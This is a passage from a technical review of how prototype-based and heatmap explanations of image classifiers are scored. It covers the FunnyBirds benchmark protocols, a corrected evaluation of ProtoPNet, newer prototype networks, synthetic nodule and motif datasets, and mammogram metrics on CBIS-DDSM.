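Suppose that a species can be identified from its beak and tail alone, or from its wings, feet and eyes alone. An explanation that names the beak and wings covers half of the first set and a third of the second, so it gets the higher score, 0.5. The reasoning is that a network with nearly perfect accuracy must use at least one of these sets. This wouldn't follow for misclassified images, so Hesse and colleagues leave them out. But the check doesn't establish which set the network used, so an explanation can get a perfect score for naming a set the network didn't use.

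The preservation check removes all the parts that are not in P and tests whether the prediction stays the same:

PC = (1/N) Σ [f(x with only the parts in P) = f(x)].

The deletion check removes the parts that are in P and tests whether the prediction changes:

DC = (1/N) Σ [f(x without the parts in P) ≠ f(x)].

An explanation could do well on all three checks by naming everything, so the fourth protocol, distractibility, penalises this. The software removes each part and each background object separately. If the class score, the total before the softmax, falls by less than 5 percent, the object or part goes into a set U of unimportant things. Then

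D = 1 − (1/N) Σ |P ∩ U| / |U|.

If U contains the feet, the eyes and two background trees, and the explanation includes only the eyes from this set, it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Completeness gives distractibility the same weight as the other three together:

completeness = ½ × [(CSDC + PC + DC)/3 + D].

Two useless explanations make this scale easier to read. One names every part and every background object in every image, and the other names nothing:

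| | Names everything | Names nothing |
|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 1 | 0 |
| PC | 1 | about 0.02 |
| DC | about 0.98 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| **Completeness** | **about 0.5** | **about 0.5** |

(The 0.02 is the chance of guessing the right species out of 50 from a bare body.) So a completeness of 0.5 is worthless, although it looks like a middling score. The lowest score that Hesse and colleagues report is 0.54, for a simple heatmap method called Input×Gradient on a vision transformer.

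If a network reacted to the entire image, an overly broad explanation would look right. Hesse and colleagues therefore report background independence, the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5 percent. They report it alongside the network's accuracy, and neither counts toward the overall score.

### Correctness

Single deletion tests whether the explanation puts the parts in the right order of importance. The software removes one part at a time and records how far the class score falls. Suppose that a bird has a class score of 12 with all its parts:

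| Part | Importance in explanation | Rank | Class score without it | Drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.35 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Wings | 0.30 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Tail | 0.20 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Feet | 0.10 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Eyes | 0.05 | 5 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The explanation has the beak and wings the wrong way round. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. With d for the difference between a part's two ranks and n for the number of parts,

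ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

Hesse and colleagues rescale the average correlation to run from 0 to 1:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρ.

This bird contributes (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. Random rankings average 0.5.

Ranks don't reflect the size of the drops, which can distort the result. Suppose a network relies almost entirely on the beak and wings, and removing the tail, feet or eyes lowers the class score by 0.03, 0.02 or 0.01, respectively. An explanation that ranks the beak and wings correctly but reverses the other three has a correlation of 0.6 and a score of 0.80. Reversing three negligible parts therefore lowers the explanation's score four times as much as swapping the two most important parts does in the table.

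An explanation can also score above 0.5 without responding to the individual image. If networks usually rely more on large parts, always ranking the parts by size would beat 0.5. Scoring that fixed order would give a better baseline, especially for methods that add up pixel values over each part.

### Contrastivity

Explanations for different species should differ. Target sensitivity tests this with two wrong species, A and B. Each shares exactly two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs don't overlap. For example, the bird might have A's beak and tail and B's wings and feet. The method being tested explains the network's score for A and then its score for B.

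Let e_A and e_B be the two explanations. PI_A is the total importance of the parts shared with A, and PI_B is the same for B. Then

TS = (1/2N) Σ ([PI_A(e_A) > PI_A(e_B)] + [PI_B(e_B) > PI_B(e_A)]).

If the beak and tail have a total importance of 0.7 in the explanation for A and 0.3 in the one for B, the method earns half a point for this bird. It earns the other half if the wings and feet have more importance in the explanation for B than in the one for A. Guessing would average 0.5. A heatmap that is identical for every species scores 0, because the totals for A and B are equal.

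Hesse and colleagues use only images in which removing A's parts lowers A's score more than removing B's parts does, and the reverse for B. Without this condition, they might penalise an explanation for correctly reporting that the network ignores a shared part.

Correctness is the single deletion score and contrastivity is the target sensitivity score. The overall score is the plain average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

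### What is known and what is estimated

The dataset's design determines which parts can distinguish the species, but not which parts a particular network uses, so Hesse and colleagues have to estimate those by removing parts. They argue that an explanation should approximate the causes of the network's output, and that experiments can reveal causes. The only exact account is the network itself, which nobody can understand, so some simplification is unavoidable. For single deletion, they assume a simplified network that processes each part separately, though they acknowledge that the real one may not.

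The assumption fails when the network can use one part in place of another. Suppose a network's class score is 10 for a complete bird, 9.8 without the beak, 9.8 without the tail, and 2 without both. Removing only the beak or only the tail lowers the score by just 0.2. If removing the eyes lowers it by 0.6, the "true" ranking places the eyes above both, even though the network depends mostly on having either the beak or the tail.

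*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two inputs play the same role and either one is enough for the network's output. Removing them one at a time then gives both an importance of zero. In an experiment in *TempShap* (2026), a forecast depended on two equally noisy copies of one signal, and removing them one at a time captured only about half of their combined contribution.

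The protocols can contradict each other about such a bird. Removing the beak and tail together would probably change the prediction, so the deletion check rewards an explanation that names them. But removing either one alone lowers the score by only 2 percent, so distractibility counts both as unimportant and penalises the same explanation.

This problem is likely to be common in FunnyBirds, because most birds have more parts than are needed to identify them. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, a bird would still match only one species about 86 percent of the time without its tail and about 96 percent of the time without its eyes. In these cases, the network is trained to give the same answer as for the complete bird. The class score may still fall by an amount that reflects something about the network, but the decision may not change.

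Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts, are a possible remedy. In the beak and tail example, ignoring the other parts, each would get (0.2 + 7.8)/2, or 4. Five parts have only 32 combinations, so covering the whole test set would take 16,000 pictures, and the training already includes birds with any number of parts missing. Shapley values would rank interchangeable parts more fairly, though they would still reduce the network to five numbers.

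The estimated truth also depends on how a part is removed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) ranked the parts by how much the network's score changed when the FunnyBirds software removed them. As expected, this ranking agreed well with the official one, with correlations of 0.76, 1.00 and 0.98 on three networks. *DECAF* then made new reference rankings by filling in the part from the surrounding pixels or covering it with background texture. The correlations with these were only 0.39, 0.31 and 0.28. The networks hadn't been trained on such pictures, so the official removals are probably the better guide. Still, the low correlations are a reason not to treat one kind of removal as the truth about a network.

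The assumption best fits a network that processes image regions separately. BagNet, which scores small patches independently and adds up the results, had the highest overall score in Hesse and colleagues' tests, at 0.90. They suggest that its structure is better suited to heatmaps. That is an advantage for anyone who wants a simple explanation, but the test is also most accurate for such a network. For other networks, a low score could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that no ranking of separate parts could be right.

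Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, later applied single deletion to photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 squares and trained the networks on images with one square blanked out, so that the test images would resemble the training data. They made the same assumption about separate features, and BagNet again ranked first. But some rankings changed. Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method that compares the image with an uninformative reference image, did better with a black reference on FunnyBirds and with a different one on photographs. A method's lead on FunnyBirds may therefore not carry over to photographs.

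Removing a whole part also can't show which of its features the network used. If removing the wings causes a large drop, the wings mattered, but the network could have used their colour, their shape or both. Purity has the same limit. Software could redraw the wings in another colour, but none of the six protocols does this.

### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Hesse and colleagues warn that comparisons between different types of explanation are not entirely fair, because there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part importances. They publish a single score for each method, but doubt that one number is enough to compare methods.

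FunnyBirds tests a version of LIME that only marks each pixel as important or unimportant. This version doesn't rank the parts, so FunnyBirds gives it 0 for single deletion and target sensitivity. A 0 in single deletion would normally mean that the explanation ranked the parts in exactly the reverse order for every bird. On a VGG16 network, LIME has an overall score of 0.30 despite a completeness of 0.91. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, has the same completeness on that network and an overall score of 0.86. Anyone who saw only the overall scores would mistakenly conclude that LIME picks out the wrong parts.

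Small differences in the overall score mean little, even between heatmaps. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the same networks, the overall scores changed by up to 0.04, and the deletion check changed by as much as 0.13 for a vision transformer. Using a test set of 2,500 birds changed the overall scores by less than 0.01, so most of this variation comes from training rather than the small number of test images.

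Hesse and colleagues colour their charts by type of explanation and advise caution when comparing different types. ProtoPNet was the only prototype network among the 24 combinations of network and explanation method they tested, so their results can't be used to compare prototype networks with each other.

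## How prototype networks score on FunnyBirds

ProtoPNet did badly in Hesse and colleagues' original tests. Its overall score was 0.48, compared with 0.90 for BagNet, and it ranked the importance of the parts worse than random guessing would. Much of this came from a programming error that Opłatek and colleagues found in the published evaluation code. Fixing it tripled ProtoPNet's correctness score.

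### ProtoPNet before and after the correction

The last two rows of the table use Opłatek and colleagues' corrected protocol scores, combined using Hesse and colleagues' formula. The other rows show the original results.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
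| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, as published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, error fixed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, error fixed, similarity maps instead of boxes | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A correctness of 0.24 means an average rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanations tended to rank the least important parts highest. Hesse and colleagues attribute the result to ProtoPNet's poor localisation and to earlier findings that its similarities make little sense to people. Both could make a ranking uninformative, but it is hard to see why they would reverse it.

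With the error fixed, the correlation is 0.50, and with similarity maps it is 0.66. The resulting correctness of 0.83 is higher than the best score among the 24 combinations in the original study, which was 0.79. The size of the parts may explain some of this, but the claim that ProtoPNet has poor correctness no longer holds.

ProtoPNet's contrastivity is still weak, at 0.56 with boxes, when guessing would average 0.5. One possible reason is that the software draws a box for every prototype of a species, however weak the match. If the bird has a species' beak but not its wings, the wing prototypes still produce boxes somewhere, and these can outweigh the boxes on the beak.

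ProtoPNet's completeness score of 0.75 averages two results. The three checks for missing parts have a mean of 0.92, but distractibility is only 0.58. This means that ProtoPNet's boxes rarely leave out an important part, but also include about 42 percent of the things that are unimportant.

Opłatek and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on three backbones and scored the similarity maps with their own version of the test, which they wrote before the official code came out. The completeness and overall columns are again calculated from their protocol scores.

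| Backbone | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The paper concludes that ResNet50 gives better explanations than VGG19 but is somewhat less accurate. VGG19 is indeed more accurate, but the two backbones have about the same overall score, which doesn't support the claim that ResNet50 gives better explanations. With ResNet50, ProtoPNet ranks the parts well but barely distinguishes between species, while with VGG19 it distinguishes between species but ranks the parts no better than chance.

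*InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) used FunnyBirds to test the InfoDisent network. Janusz and colleagues later reported overall scores of 0.73 for their own ProtoQuant and 0.68 for InfoDisent, but still used the old figure of 0.48 for ProtoPNet. ProtoQuant has no clear lead over ProtoPNet's corrected score of 0.69 or 0.74, because retraining alone can move a score by 0.04. Rymarczyk and Zieliński worked on both the correction and ProtoQuant, so the mistake is evidently easy to repeat.

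### A check of 1,000 patches

Hesse and colleagues also ran a simpler test of ProtoPNet, without the six protocols. They compared each of 1,000 patches that the network had marked in test images with the picture of the matching prototype.

Only 510 of the patches touched a bird part that also appeared in the prototype's picture. This count tests whether "this looks like that" would make sense to a person. If the network matches a beak with a wing, the explanation is useless even if it accurately reflects the network's calculation. Hesse and colleagues admit that a person might see some likeness between different parts in real photographs, but the cartoon beaks and wings look nothing alike.

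Another 26.3 percent of the patches touched none of the five parts, which points to poor localisation. These patches lie on the background or on the bird's plain body, which is the same in every species, so nothing visible in them could help identify the bird.

Finally, 18.5 percent of the patches contained four or five parts. A box that large covers nearly the whole bird, so a user can't tell which part produced the match.

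The large boxes also inflate the figure of 510, because a box with four or five parts will share one with almost any prototype. If all 185 of these boxes did so, only 325 of the 1,000 patches were both reasonably small and on a matching part. About a third of the patches would then be explanations a person could use.

The check can't distinguish a bad match from a badly drawn box, so some of the 26.3 percent could be errors in drawing the box, like those Xu-Darme (2023) illustrates with bird photographs.

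### Four newer prototype networks

*Tell me why* extends the comparison to PIP-Net, ST-ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and a new network, ProtoFM. ST-ProtoPNet learns two kinds of prototype, some close to the boundary between classes and some far from it. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its backbone. ProtoFM adds a small trainable classifier to a large, frozen pretrained vision model.

The study also changes how it converts prototypes into part importances. It spreads each prototype's contribution over the image in proportion to how strongly each location matches the prototype, so a large box no longer inflates the importance of everything inside it. For example, if a prototype adds 2 points to the class score, and 60 percent of its match is on the beak, 20 percent on the eyes and 20 percent on the background, the beak gets 1.2 points and the eyes get 0.4.

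| Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean as published | Mean of the three | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 6 |

The two columns of means differ because the published means match an average of the three dimensions plus accuracy and background independence, while Hesse and colleagues average only the three dimensions. All four networks have nearly perfect accuracy and background independence, so including them raises all four means, PIP-Net's the most.

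*Tell me why* concludes that ProtoFM beats all 24 of the original combinations. This is wrong under either formula, because BagNet scores 0.90 to ProtoFM's 0.88 on the three dimensions and 0.94 to 0.92 on all five numbers. The gap is small enough to treat the two as equal, which is still a very good result for a prototype network.

PIP-Net's explanations leave out too much. The prediction stayed the same in 22 percent of images when only the parts in the explanation were kept, and changed in only 21 percent when those parts were removed. PIP-Net's completeness score is 0.61, not far above the 0.5 that an empty explanation would get.

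PIP-Net's contrastivity of exactly 0 is harder to interpret, since even guessing would score higher. *Tell me why* takes it to mean that PIP-Net's prototypes often miss the features that distinguish the species. Ties could also explain the score, because the protocol counts them as failures. PIP-Net uses about two prototypes per prediction, so its explanation for a wrong species may contain none and give every part the same importance, 0. But the protocol should exclude most such images, because removing parts can't lower a class score that is already zero. I would want to know how many images were left, and how many of them were ties, before treating this 0 as a flaw in PIP-Net.

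ProtoViT has the opposite problem to PIP-Net. Its explanations almost always include the important parts, but its distractibility is only 0.40, so they also include most of the unimportant ones.

### Consistency and stability with exact part masks

*Tell me why* also adapts Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores. FunnyBirds has an exact mask for each of the five parts, so the new version needs neither keypoints nor a box. A prototype counts as marking a part if

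max (r × A) > 0.1

anywhere inside that part's mask. Here A is the strength of the match at each location, and r is the prototype's contribution to the class score. The rest of the calculation follows the original equations, except that it goes through the classes one at a time, counts only the prototypes that appear in the prediction for that class, and averages the results. This allows for networks whose classes share prototypes.

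| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The stability score is of little use here because every network scores close to 1. On CUB, scores on the same kind of test range from about 20 to 90 percent. Noise that moves a prototype between crowded keypoints in a photograph may have no effect in FunnyBirds, where each bird has only five well-separated parts.

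ProtoViT's consistency of 0 may be partly due to the threshold. Suppose a prototype adds 0.15 to the class score and matches the tail with a strength of 0.6. The product, 0.09, is below the threshold, so the prototype doesn't count as marking the tail, even if it matches only the tail in every image. ProtoViT divides each prediction among about 504 prototypes, so many contributions could be this small. Such prototypes would mark no parts before or after noise is added, so they would get a perfect stability score and a consistency score of 0.

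*Tell me why* instead reports that individual ProtoViT prototypes match different parts from one image to the next, which would also explain the scores. Repeating the test with a threshold of 0.01 would help show which explanation is right.

ProtoFM's results show how little the overall mean depends on consistency. Without the training term that ties its prototypes to the backbone's features, consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but the published mean fell only from 0.92 to 0.90.

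### How much of the prediction the user sees

An explanation usually shows a few prototypes, even if the network used hundreds. *Tell me why* therefore proposes the Score Explained by Composition (SEC), the share of the class score that comes from the prototypes on display:

SEC = (sum of the displayed contributions) / (total class score).

If a bird's class score is 7.5 and the four displayed prototypes contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the SEC is 3.0/7.5, or 40 percent. Without this number, the user would probably assume that the four prototypes account for the whole decision. According to *Tell me why*, the displayed prototypes often contribute less than half of the class score.

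A display of four prototypes may explain very little of ProtoViT's score. If all 504 of its prototypes contributed equally, four would account for less than 1 percent. Real contributions are unequal, so the true figure is probably higher, but the comparison of the four networks doesn't include SEC values.

SEC takes little compute and is easy to understand, and I see no good reason to leave it out of an explanation. But it doesn't measure whether the displayed prototypes mean anything. PIP-Net could show both of its prototypes and score 100 percent, and its explanation would still fail most of the preservation and deletion checks.

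### Splitting PIP-Net's mixed prototypes

Michalski and colleagues used FunnyBirds to develop YoursProtoP, their method for splitting a prototype that mixes two things. They trained five PIP-Nets with a ConvNeXt backbone. They used the part masks to find prototypes whose ten best patches showed at least two combinations of parts, each in at least two patches. They then split these prototypes one at a time, starting with the most mixed.

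Splitting prototypes on FunnyBirds raised pattern purity, measured only on the split prototypes, but lowered accuracy, whereas splitting ten prototypes on CUB left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that each FunnyBirds prediction depends on very few prototypes, so changing one has a larger effect. The method also resets the class weights of the split prototypes and retrains them for only one pass through the data, which may not be enough after many splits.

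PIP-Net's consistency was 1.00 in *Tell me why*, yet Michalski and colleagues found mixed prototypes to split in theirs. The two groups trained different networks and also used different measures. One of the mixed prototypes matched a red wing with a leg in some patches and only a leg in others. It would count as consistent because the leg is always there, but its pattern purity is 0.5 because it matches two combinations.

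The masks made mixed prototypes much easier to find than they would be in practice. For photographs, Michalski and colleagues had to choose prototypes by comparing the network's features instead, so the FunnyBirds experiment is a better test of the splitting than of the search.

### Synthetic nodules and planted motifs

In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate synthetic images of simplified lung nodules with six known attributes: roundness, spikes, edge sharpness, size, brightness and internal structure. A fixed rule turns the attributes into a score from 1 to 5, like a radiologist's rating of how likely a nodule is to be cancer.

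Gallée and colleagues tested two prototype networks, HierViT and Proto-Caps. For each attribute, these networks show a training image with a similar value instead of marking a part. With 1,800 training images, the prototype had the right value in 88 to 100 percent of cases for HierViT and 86 to 99.5 percent for Proto-Caps, depending on the attribute. When they calculated the final score from the prototypes alone, it was right in 97.7 percent of cases for HierViT and 98.8 percent for Proto-Caps.

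These figures are less impressive than they look, because a value on a five-point scale counts as right if it is within one step of the true value. If the five values were equally common, always answering 3 would be right 60 percent of the time.

In a further test, the networks had learned the effect of an oval shape only for nodules without internal structure. In the rule, a more oval shape raises the score of these nodules but lowers the score of nodules with internal structure. In a second test, HierViT's attention maps followed the general outline of the nodule and matched the regions for individual attributes poorly. A prototype can therefore have the right value even when the network has learned the wrong rule or highlights the wrong place.

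McConnell, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinPNet*, planted the evidence for each class more directly, in synthetic images that contain many small patterns of three connected dots. Most patterns occur in both classes, but each class also has one pattern of its own. Their prototype network classified every image correctly in all five training runs, and in each run its activation maps marked the planted pattern for at least one class.

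In one run, the network used white space to represent the absence of a pattern. This is sensible with two classes, because an image without the first pattern must belong to the second. A person would see only an empty patch, and a part-based measure would count the prototype as a failure, even though it correctly reflects how the network classifies images.

McConnell and colleagues then applied the network to images of real lung tumours, for which nobody knows the right prototypes. It distinguished two types of cancer with 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 60.5 percent for always choosing the more common type. Replacing the learned prototypes with random patches of tissue lowered accuracy by only 6.2 percentage points. Good accuracy on real tissue is therefore weak evidence that the network has found meaningful patterns, so the synthetic test was worth doing.

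### From cartoon birds to photographs

Hesse and colleagues argue that their findings seem to carry over to real images because they agree with earlier work, including a study in which people found ProtoPNet's similarities unconvincing. The check of 1,000 patches supports this. The correctness score of 0.24 also seemed to support it, but the programming error had produced that score, so agreement with earlier work can make a mistake harder to notice.

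Using more realistic images barely changed the results, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the added photographic backgrounds had nothing to do with the species. On CUB, a network can gain accuracy by using the sea behind a gull, so ProtoPNet's perfect background independence on FunnyBirds is little evidence that it ignores backgrounds on CUB.

A male cardinal has a red crest, red wings and a red tail, so a prototype that responds to red anywhere on the bird can help to identify it. FunnyBirds species are random combinations of parts, so the colour of the wings is almost no help in predicting the tail. With only 4 beaks for 50 species, each beak belongs to about 12 species on average, and the network has to combine several parts to identify a bird. Confusing two parts therefore probably causes more errors on FunnyBirds than on CUB, and networks would tend to learn prototypes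 that separate parts better than those learned from photographs.

PIP-Net's results fit this prediction. Its consistency is 100 percent on FunnyBirds but only 49.8 percent on CUB in Carretero and colleagues' comparison. The two versions of the score differ greatly, which could explain some of the gap, but it would be rash to expect a score near 100 percent on real birds.

Comparisons between networks may carry over from FunnyBirds to photographs better than the scores do. With the corrected figures, ProtoQuant and ProtoPNet score about the same on FunnyBirds, and their purity on CUB test photographs is almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.46. But two networks are far too few to establish a pattern, and the uncorrected 0.48 would have suggested the opposite.

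Hesse and colleagues recommend using benchmarks with natural photographs alongside FunnyBirds, and Gallée and colleagues warn that their results don't transfer directly to real nodules. Researchers could also use synthetic images to test how the differences from real images affect the scores. They could give most red-winged species a red tail, or put some species in front of water in 90 percent of the training images, and then remove these correlations from the test images. If the prototypes became less consistent or moved to the water, that would show how much the current scores depend on parts and backgrounds that vary independently.

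## Scores against radiologists' annotations in mammograms

Tests of medical prototypes rely on radiologists' outlines and descriptions of abnormalities, because researchers can't plant the evidence in a real medical image and diseased tissue has no equivalent of CUB's 15 bird parts. Nearly every bird photograph shows a beak or a wing, but a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, may show one or more lesions anywhere in the tissue. These lesions have no fixed set of parts for the consistency score to count.

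*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of measures for this situation and applies them to CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of 3,103 mammograms from 1,566 patients. The dataset's annotations distinguish masses (lumps) from calcifications (calcium deposits) and describe both in terms from BI-RADS, a standard reporting system for breast images. The terms cover a mass's shape and margin, such as irregular with a spiky edge, and a calcification's morphology (the form of the deposits) and distribution. Combining them gives 132 categories, 70 for masses and 62 for calcifications.

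### The seven properties

For each prototype, Pathak and colleagues find the ten training images with the highest scores and take a patch of 130 by 130 pixels around each match. The full images measure 1,536 by 768 pixels. They count a prototype as relevant if at least one of its ten patches contains the centre of an annotated abnormality.

Let G be the number of prototypes with a non-zero weight for any class, R the number of relevant ones, U the number of different categories among the relevant ones, and T the total number of categories, here 132.

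| Property | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Size of the explanation | G for the whole network; average number of contributing prototypes for one image |
| Relevance | Share of prototypes that ever match an abnormality | R / G |
| Specialisation | Average purity of the relevant prototypes | Σ purity / R |
| Uniqueness | Variety among the relevant prototypes | U / R |
| Coverage | Share of all categories that have a prototype | U / T |
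| Localisation | Overlap with the radiologist's region | Average IoU over the test images |
| Class-specificity | Share of relevant prototypes that favour the right class | Σ align / R |

Purity is defined as it is for birds, but with categories of abnormality instead of body parts. Suppose that four of a prototype's ten patches contain masses, one contains a calcification and five show only normal tissue. The prototype is relevant, its category is "mass" and its purity is 0.4. The five patches of normal tissue lower its purity as much as five calcifications would.

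Align is 1 if the prototype's largest weight is for the class in which its category is more common, and 0 otherwise. For example, if most irregular, spiky masses in the data are malignant, a prototype for them should have its largest weight for "malignant".

### Three networks on CBIS-DDSM

Pathak and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms. BRAIxProtoPNet++ adds a second network that processes the whole image and helps train the prototype network. It also takes each prototype from a different training image. All three models used a ConvNeXt backbone, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

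| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 ± 83 |
| Contributing to one image | 398 | 400 | 27 |
| Relevance | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| Purity, abnormality type | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Purity, mass shape | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Purity, mass margin | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
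| Purity, calcification morphology | 0.30 ± 0.22 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.09 |
| Purity, calcification distribution | 0.24 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.09 |
| Uniqueness | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.12 |
| Coverage | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| Class-specificity | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |
| IoU, strongest prototype | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.00 |
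| IoU, ten strongest | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.01 |
| IoU, all prototypes | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.06 |

These results are poor, even though the networks classify reasonably well. Their areas under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they separate malignant from benign images, were 75 to 79 percent, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt classifier. Roughly two thirds of their prototypes did not match an abnormality in any of their ten best patches. Some matched normal tissue, the edge of the image or the black background. On a second collection of mammograms, ProtoPNet learned several prototypes for the same chest muscle.

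ProtoPNet has the highest purity for abnormality type, and PIP-Net has the highest purity for all four finer descriptions. Pathak and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet is better at separating masses from calcifications and PIP-Net at representing particular kinds of each. The evidence for this is weak, because PIP-Net trails by 0.06 on abnormality type, where its score has a standard deviation of 0.13, and leads by only 0.02 to 0.06 on the finer descriptions.

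The purity rows are also hard to compare with each other. Every patch that contains an oval mass also contains a mass, so a prototype can't be purer for shape than for type. But PIP-Net averages 0.35 for mass shape and 0.31 for type. The averages probably cover different sets of prototypes. The rows for shape and margin may include only the mass prototypes, for example.

Low purity here comes mostly from patches that miss the centre of any lesion, not from prototypes that mix masses with calcifications. There are only these two types, so if all ten patches contained an abnormality, the more frequent type would appear in at least five and purity would be at least 0.5. ProtoPNet's purity is 0.37, so many of the best matches of even its relevant prototypes miss. PIP-Net, also with a ConvNeXt backbone, had a purity of 0.92 on birds. Some of the misses could be errors in placing the patch, and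 Pathak and colleagues leave the effect of other ways of drawing patches to future work.

### What chance would give

Relevance is a lenient measure because only one of the ten patches has to hit an abnormality. Each patch covers 1.4 percent of the image. If each image had one abnormality and the ten patches landed at random, at least one patch would contain its centre about 13 percent of the time. But lesions lie in the breast, and much of a mammogram is black. If the breast filled half the image and the patches landed only there, the chance would rise to 25 percent, which is close to the 28 to 36 percent that the networks achieved.

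The purity scores are more reassuring. If prototypes were placed at random, most of those that counted as relevant would have only one hit, so their average purity would be about 0.11. The networks' purity for abnormality type is two to three times as high, so at least some of their relevant prototypes respond to lesions.

The baseline for class-specificity is 0.5, because there are two classes and random weights would favour the right one half the time. ProtoPNet's score of 0.52 is barely above this, although Pathak and colleagues describe most relevant prototypes as associated with the correct class. A radiologist who saw that a lesion resembled one of ProtoPNet's malignant prototypes would learn almost nothing about whether such lesions tend to be malignant.

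### High ratios from few prototypes

PIP-Net has the best uniqueness and class-specificity, but it also has far fewer relevant prototypes. Pathak and colleagues give the counts for one run of PIP-Net and one of BRAIxProtoPNet++:

| | PIP-Net | BRAIxProtoPNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 48 | 400 |
| Relevant prototypes | 16 | 135 |
| Different categories among them | 10 | 33 |
| Relevance | 16/48 = 0.33 | 135/400 = 0.34 |
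| Uniqueness | 10/16 = 0.625 | 33/135 = 0.24 |
| Coverage | 10/132 = 0.08 | 33/132 = 0.25 |

PIP-Net's uniqueness is more than twice as high, although it represents fewer than a third as many categories. Repeats are harder to avoid with 135 relevant prototypes than with PIP-Net's 16. If both networks picked a category for each relevant prototype at random from the same 33, all equally likely, the 16 prototypes would cover about 13 categories, a uniqueness of 0.80. The 135 would cover nearly all 33, a uniqueness of 0.24. This gap would be larger than the real one, although both networks would be choosing in the same way.

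In the extreme case, a network with a single relevant prototype always has a uniqueness of 1. If that prototype also favours the right class, its class-specificity is 1 too, while its coverage is below 0.01. Pathak and colleagues therefore advise reading uniqueness together with relevance and coverage. The number of relevant prototypes should also be in the table, because

coverage = uniqueness × R / T,

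so the two scores differ only by that number and a constant.

A good class-specificity score is also less convincing when the numbers are small. Sixteen coin tosses give at least ten heads 23 percent of the time, while 135 tosses give at least 82 heads, a similar share, less than 1 percent of the time.

A doctor could look through the 27 prototypes that contribute to an average PIP-Net prediction, but could hardly look through ProtoPNet's 398. But the doctor also needs most of the prototypes to be relevant, and in this run 32 of PIP-Net's 48 were irrelevant.

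### Overlap with the radiologist's region

Localisation scores rise as more prototypes are counted. BRAIxProtoPNet++ scores highest when all are counted, which Pathak and colleagues attribute to its 400 prototypes. The prototype networks reached an IoU of 0.04 to 0.07 with one region per image and 0.10 to 0.13 with ten. GMIC, an ordinary mammogram classifier, reached 0.05 with six. Pathak and colleagues also conclude that prototype networks find lesions better than GMIC, but the networks needed more regions than GMIC to reach their higher scores.

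*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared prototypes with boxes drawn by physicians on mammograms and images of bowel polyps, and found a similar mean IoU of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.29. This wide spread suggests that many prototypes barely overlapped the boxes while others fitted them well.

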